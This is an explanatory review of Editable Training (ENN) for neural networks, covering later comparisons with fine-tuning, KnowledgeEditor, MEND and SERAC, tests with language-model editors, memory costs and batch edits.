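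The drawdown of 0.17 is less informative, because the paper does not report an ordinary model with the smaller step size. Smaller steps can reduce damage on their own, since the editor stops as soon as the target is ahead and is less likely to overshoot. Sinitsin et al. did tune the editor's settings as they had on CIFAR-10, so 0.001 may already have been the best step size for the ordinary model. But without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.35 to 0.17 depends on Editable Training. The smaller steps also made edits slower, at 5.5 steps each.

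The edits were rather artificial. The authors sampled the target translations from the ordinarily trained Transformer at a temperature of 1.2, which makes less probable words somewhat more common. No person wrote or checked them. A similar model usually assigns fairly high probability to such translations, so the edit may need only a small change. A human translator might choose a term or sentence structure to which the model assigns very low probability, and training the model to produce it could do more damage.

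The 100% success rate also shows only that the target became more probable than every translation on a fixed list, which a different copy of the model had produced before the edit. The edit changes the probabilities of translations outside the list too, so one of them could become more probable than the target and be the model's output. A stricter test would have the edited model translate the sentence again and check whether it produces the target.

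## What happened when other researchers tested the method?

Later tests gave mixed results. Editable Training made several image classifiers and small language models easier to correct. But in one comparison it badly damaged three of five image networks, and in two other comparisons it performed poorly with many edits at once. Most of these tests used a modified version of the method. Later papers often call it ENN, short for editable neural networks, whichever version they use.

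### A comparison of sixteen repair methods

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test on image classifiers. It compares 16 methods on five datasets, with three runs of each method and separate images for repair and testing. The researchers first reproduced each method's results on its original data, but the paper gives no figures from this step.

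Editable Training lowered accuracy by more than 10% on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and UTKFace (a collection of face photographs). You et al. labeled these networks "corrupted" and did not score them further. The method worked on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR10S (a version of CIFAR-10 in which some images have no color).

The failure on CIFAR-10 is surprising because Sinitsin and colleagues had trained editable networks on that dataset with almost no loss of accuracy. You and colleagues used a different network, VGG16, which started with an error rate of about 14%, compared with 6% for the 2020 ResNet-18. On ImageNet, Sinitsin and colleagues used distillation to keep the network close to the original, and they got their best results by editing an extra layer. You and colleagues describe Editable Training only as retraining with a new objective, and they blame the failures on how drastically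 that objective changes training. The method may need careful adjustment for each network, but a flaw in how they adapted it could also explain the failures.

They also report that Editable Training fixed 36.49% of faults while introducing 12.39% new ones. These figures seem to describe CIFAR10S, where their table lists new errors as 12.45% of the test images. The original network misclassified about 3,446 of the 10,000 images. The new one corrected about 1,257 of these but misclassified about 1,245 that the original had classified correctly. At least a quarter of the predictions changed, but the number of errors stayed almost the same, so drawdown, as the 2020 paper defined it, would have been close to zero.

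Much of this may not have been repair. Two equally accurate networks trained separately on the same data usually disagree on many images. Retraining the ordinary network from a different random start might also have corrected many errors and introduced about as many, but the study did not include this control. It compared one retrained network with the original, whereas Sinitsin and colleagues measured the damage from correcting a single image after training. The 12% of new errors therefore resulted from replacing the network, and is weak evidence of how much damage an edit does.

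Editable Training did better on robustness, which the 2020 experiments had not measured. When You and colleagues attacked each network with images altered slightly to cause mistakes, the attacks succeeded about 80% less often on MNIST and 24% less often on CIFAR10S than they did against the original networks. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points on each dataset.

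Editable Training took much longer than the 2020 paper would suggest. Sinitsin and colleagues had reported that training took 2.5 times as long as usual, and an ordinary network can learn MNIST in minutes. In the new tests, Editable Training took 78 hours on MNIST and 323 hours (more than 13 days) on CIFAR10S, longer than any other method on either dataset. FSGMix, which fine-tunes a network on extra images resembling its failures, took nine minutes on MNIST and under three hours on CIFAR10S. You and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy with the 2020 paper. They still recommend Editable Training for small networks "if time permits", partly because it needs no data beyond the training set.

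### Edits by language models

Ropinski and Kranz tested whether preparing a network for one kind of edit also helps with another. They used language models as editors, which could run a classifier and read some of its weights before writing new values. Each editor received five or eight examples of what to change and 64 images whose predictions should stay the same. The editor could make at most eight changes to the weights before submitting the result.

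The requests covered groups of images instead of single images. Examples were moving a bird species to another class and correcting a frequent confusion between two classes. Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit on new images. Success was the share of target images that the edited network classified as requested. The side effect was the share of other predictions that the edit changed or, for corrections, made wrong. The net score was success minus side effect.

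Their version of ENN differs from the original in several ways:

- It rehearses edits only to the final layer, because the language models mostly edited that layer in a preliminary study. The 2020 image experiments edited the whole network, a chain of layers or an added layer.
- Each rehearsed edit takes one or five gradient steps, with no stopping condition.
- Each edit uses four images of one concept, and the loss then checks four other images of it. The training objective therefore rewards generalization directly, which the 2020 CIFAR-10 procedure did not.

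Ropinski and Kranz compared ENN with standard training and with label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain by giving every class a small share of the target probability. They also tested their own method, Edit-Ready Training, which applies simple weight changes during training, like those the language models make. The table gives mean net scores over nine combinations of dataset, task and network, followed by three individual results. ViT (vision transformer) is an image network that uses the Transformer design.

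| Test | Editor | Standard | Label smoothing | ENN | Edit-Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine | GPT-6 Astra | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Mean of all nine | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Fix a confusion, Entity-30, ResNet-50 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Relabel a bird species, Waterbirds, ViT | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Fix misclassified sketches, PACS, ViT | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

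ENN raised the mean score by 0.08 for both editors. It helped most where the standard network was hard to edit, but it made the results worse in the last row. The average gain is statistically significant if each edit counts as a separate observation. If each of the nine combinations counts once, the gain for Opus is not significant (p = 0.17), so it may not hold on other datasets. Edit-Ready Training's small lead over ENN is not significant for either editor.

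Averaged over the nine combinations, ENN raised Opus's success from about 64% to 74%, but the side effect also rose slightly, from 4.3% to 5.4%. In the 2020 experiments, nearly every edit succeeded with or without Editable Training, and the improvement was in locality. This difference makes sense because the 2020 editor kept going until the target label was in first place, so a network that was harder to edit suffered more damage. With a language model, editing can stop earlier, after only partial success, so the same difficulty leads to failed edits.

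The size of the edits supports this explanation. On Waterbirds with ResNet-18, Opus typically changed the final layer almost five times as much in the standard network as in the ENN one. ENN training did make small changes sufficient, even though it had not used this kind of editor.

Three open-weight language models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma-4-26B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gained nothing on average from ENN. The benefit had varied by editor in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, where Editable Training helped plain gradient descent more than RMSProp.

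ENN reduced accuracy in You and colleagues' tests, but not in Ropinski and Kranz's. Before any edit, the ENN networks were four to six points more accurate than the standard ones on Waterbirds and within two points of them on the other datasets. One reason may be that Ropinski and Kranz considered only training settings that kept validation accuracy within two points of standard training. They also started from networks trained on ImageNet and rehearsed edits to a single layer, which is probably much easier than making a whole network editable from scratch.

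### Early objections and small language models

Researchers working on language models had tested the method several years earlier. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) objected that Editable Training required compute-heavy special training, depended on many settings, and only penalized side effects without guaranteeing that they would stay small. They proposed KnowledgeEditor, a separate network that takes a fact to be changed and predicts how to alter the language model's weights. The language model needs no special training.

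De Cao and colleagues criticized the 2020 paper for not measuring how many other predictions an edit preserved, or whether the edit also worked on paraphrases. They wanted an editor to leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged, even wrong ones, because a company may already have analyzed and tested a model's behavior in detail.

The criticism of the measures is convincing, but De Cao and colleagues did not include Editable Training in their experiments, so their objections to the method were arguments rather than experimental results. The concern about settings looks stronger after the failures that You and colleagues found. The lack of a guarantee is a weaker objection, because KnowledgeEditor has no firm guarantee either. It aims to keep side effects below a fixed limit, but its training enforces that limit only approximately and only on samples of the data.

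Mitchell and colleagues then compared the two methods directly. They also introduced MEND, which trains small extra networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more precise change to the weights. Like KnowledgeEditor, MEND doesn't change the language model until someone makes an edit.

The test covered three small models with 82 million to 139 million weights. One checked facts, one answered questions, and one continued passages from Wikipedia. Success again includes paraphrases or, for the Wikipedia text, shortened passages. The table gives drawdown in perplexity for the Wikipedia text and as a fraction for the other two tasks (0.003 is 0.3 percentage points of accuracy).

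| Editor | Success: fact-checking | Success: question answering | Success: Wikipedia text | Drawdown: fact-checking | Drawdown: question answering | Drawdown: Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.29 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.938 |
| ENN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.003 | <0.001 | 0.094 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.004 | <0.001 | 0.595 |
| MEND | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.225 |

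ENN had a higher success score than KnowledgeEditor on all three tasks. It was the best method overall on Wikipedia text, with three times the success of fine-tuning and a tenth of the drawdown. That task is demanding because the edited model has to produce a chosen continuation of ten tokens (words or parts of words) instead of a short answer. For question answering, fine-tuning was nearly as good as ENN.

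These results are impressive given that Mitchell and colleagues tested a reduced version of the method. Their ENN made each edit in a single gradient step to save computation, whereas the original editor could take up to ten on CIFAR-10. They also simplified the editing loss by dropping the comparison between the target and the model's top answer. The original editor used that comparison as its stopping test, which a one-step editor does not need. All the results come from one random seed, so small differences between ENN and MEND are little evidence that either is better.

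### Why large models need so much memory

Mitchell and colleagues could not run ENN on their larger models, which had 2.7 billion to 11 billion weights, because it needed more memory than was available on the single graphics processor (GPU) they used.

Training the largest model, T5-XXL, with ENN and the Adam optimizer takes about 220 GB of memory, before counting the intermediate results from every layer. Each of the model's 11 billion weights takes four bytes at standard precision, so the weights alone need 44 GB, which filled the largest GPU available to Mitchell and colleagues. ENN training adds a copy of the original model for comparison (44 GB) and a gradient for every weight (44 GB). Adam also stores two running averages for each weight (88 GB).

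Sinitsin and colleagues saved memory by editing only some of the layers, but the saving is limited. Even if an edit changes only the last layer, ENN adjusts all the earlier layers so that the edit will work well, and it needs gradients and intermediate results for all of them. MEND keeps the original weights fixed, so it needs no second copy of them and trains far fewer weights.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to ENN because no optimized version was available. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them later, could reduce its memory use. They also tried to train it at half precision, which would have halved the memory for the weights, but the training became unstable. Even with these savings, ENN would need a fairly large amount of memory to hold the second copy of the model. A laboratory with many GPUs could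 spread the load across them, so the test shows that ENN needs a lot of memory for large models, but not how well it would edit them. The owner would also have to repeat the training for every new model.

### Many edits at once

Someone maintaining a model would probably collect many mistakes and correct them together. "Editable Neural Networks" reports up to 25 edits made one after another, but does not claim that the method can handle simultaneous edits. Mitchell and colleagues tested simultaneous edits on the question-answering model, training ENN and MEND separately for each number of edits.

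| Edits made together | ENN success | ENN drawdown | MEND success | MEND drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | <0.001 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.007 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.011 |
| 75 | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.011 |
| 125 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 0.67 | 0.012 |

ENN's success fell sharply between 5 and 25 edits, while its drawdown stayed low. The edits seem to have mostly failed to take effect, rather than causing widespread side effects.

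The single gradient step probably contributed. Suppose g_i is the gradient for edit i and the editor takes one step of size α along the sum of all the gradients. For small steps, the loss on edit j changes by about

−α(‖g_j‖² + Σ g_i · g_j)

where the sum covers all the other edits. The first term is the intended improvement. The others are interference, which can help or hurt, and their number grows with the number of edits. An editor that takes several steps can recompute the gradients and correct the answers that are still wrong, but a one-step editor has no second chance.

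However, MEND also makes its changes in one step and still succeeded on 67% of 125 edits. It transforms each gradient separately before adding them up, so it can learn to make changes that interfere less with each other. The original ten-step editor might have done better than the one-step version and closed some of the gap, but none of these papers tested it.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), by the same five researchers, reports worse locality for ENN. They made ten simultaneous edits to T5-large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights, after training ENN on groups of ten edits.

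| Editor | Success | Drawdown (share of unrelated answers changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 | 0.054 |
| ENN | 0.786 | 0.354 |
| MEND | 0.823 | 0.187 |
| Cache | 0.944 | 0.051 |
| SERAC | 0.986 | 0.009 |

ENN made more of the requested changes than fine-tuning did, but it also changed more than a third of the answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting drawdown from success, as the researchers did in a later comparison, gives fine-tuning a score of 0.52 and ENN 0.43. With 75 edits, drawdown exceeded success for both ENN and MEND.

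The drawdown of 0.354 counts every changed answer, even a different wording of the same one, so it does not mean that accuracy fell by 35 points, and it is not comparable with the 2020 figures. But fine-tuning was scored on the same measure and changed far fewer answers. This is the clearest case in which Editable Training did badly at what it was meant to improve.

The two best methods in the table do not change the model's weights. SERAC, the new method in the paper, stores the edits in a separate memory. One small network decides whether a stored edit applies to a new question, and if one does, another network answers it. The cache is simpler. It stores the model's internal representation of each edited question and returns the new answer whenever another question has a similar representation.

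The cache resembles the lookup table that Sinitsin and colleagues had rejected because it would fail when an input changed slightly. The cache largely avoids that problem for paraphrased questions by comparing internal representations. But in the earlier test on Wikipedia text, a similar cache had a success score of about 0.001, compared with 0.93 for ENN.
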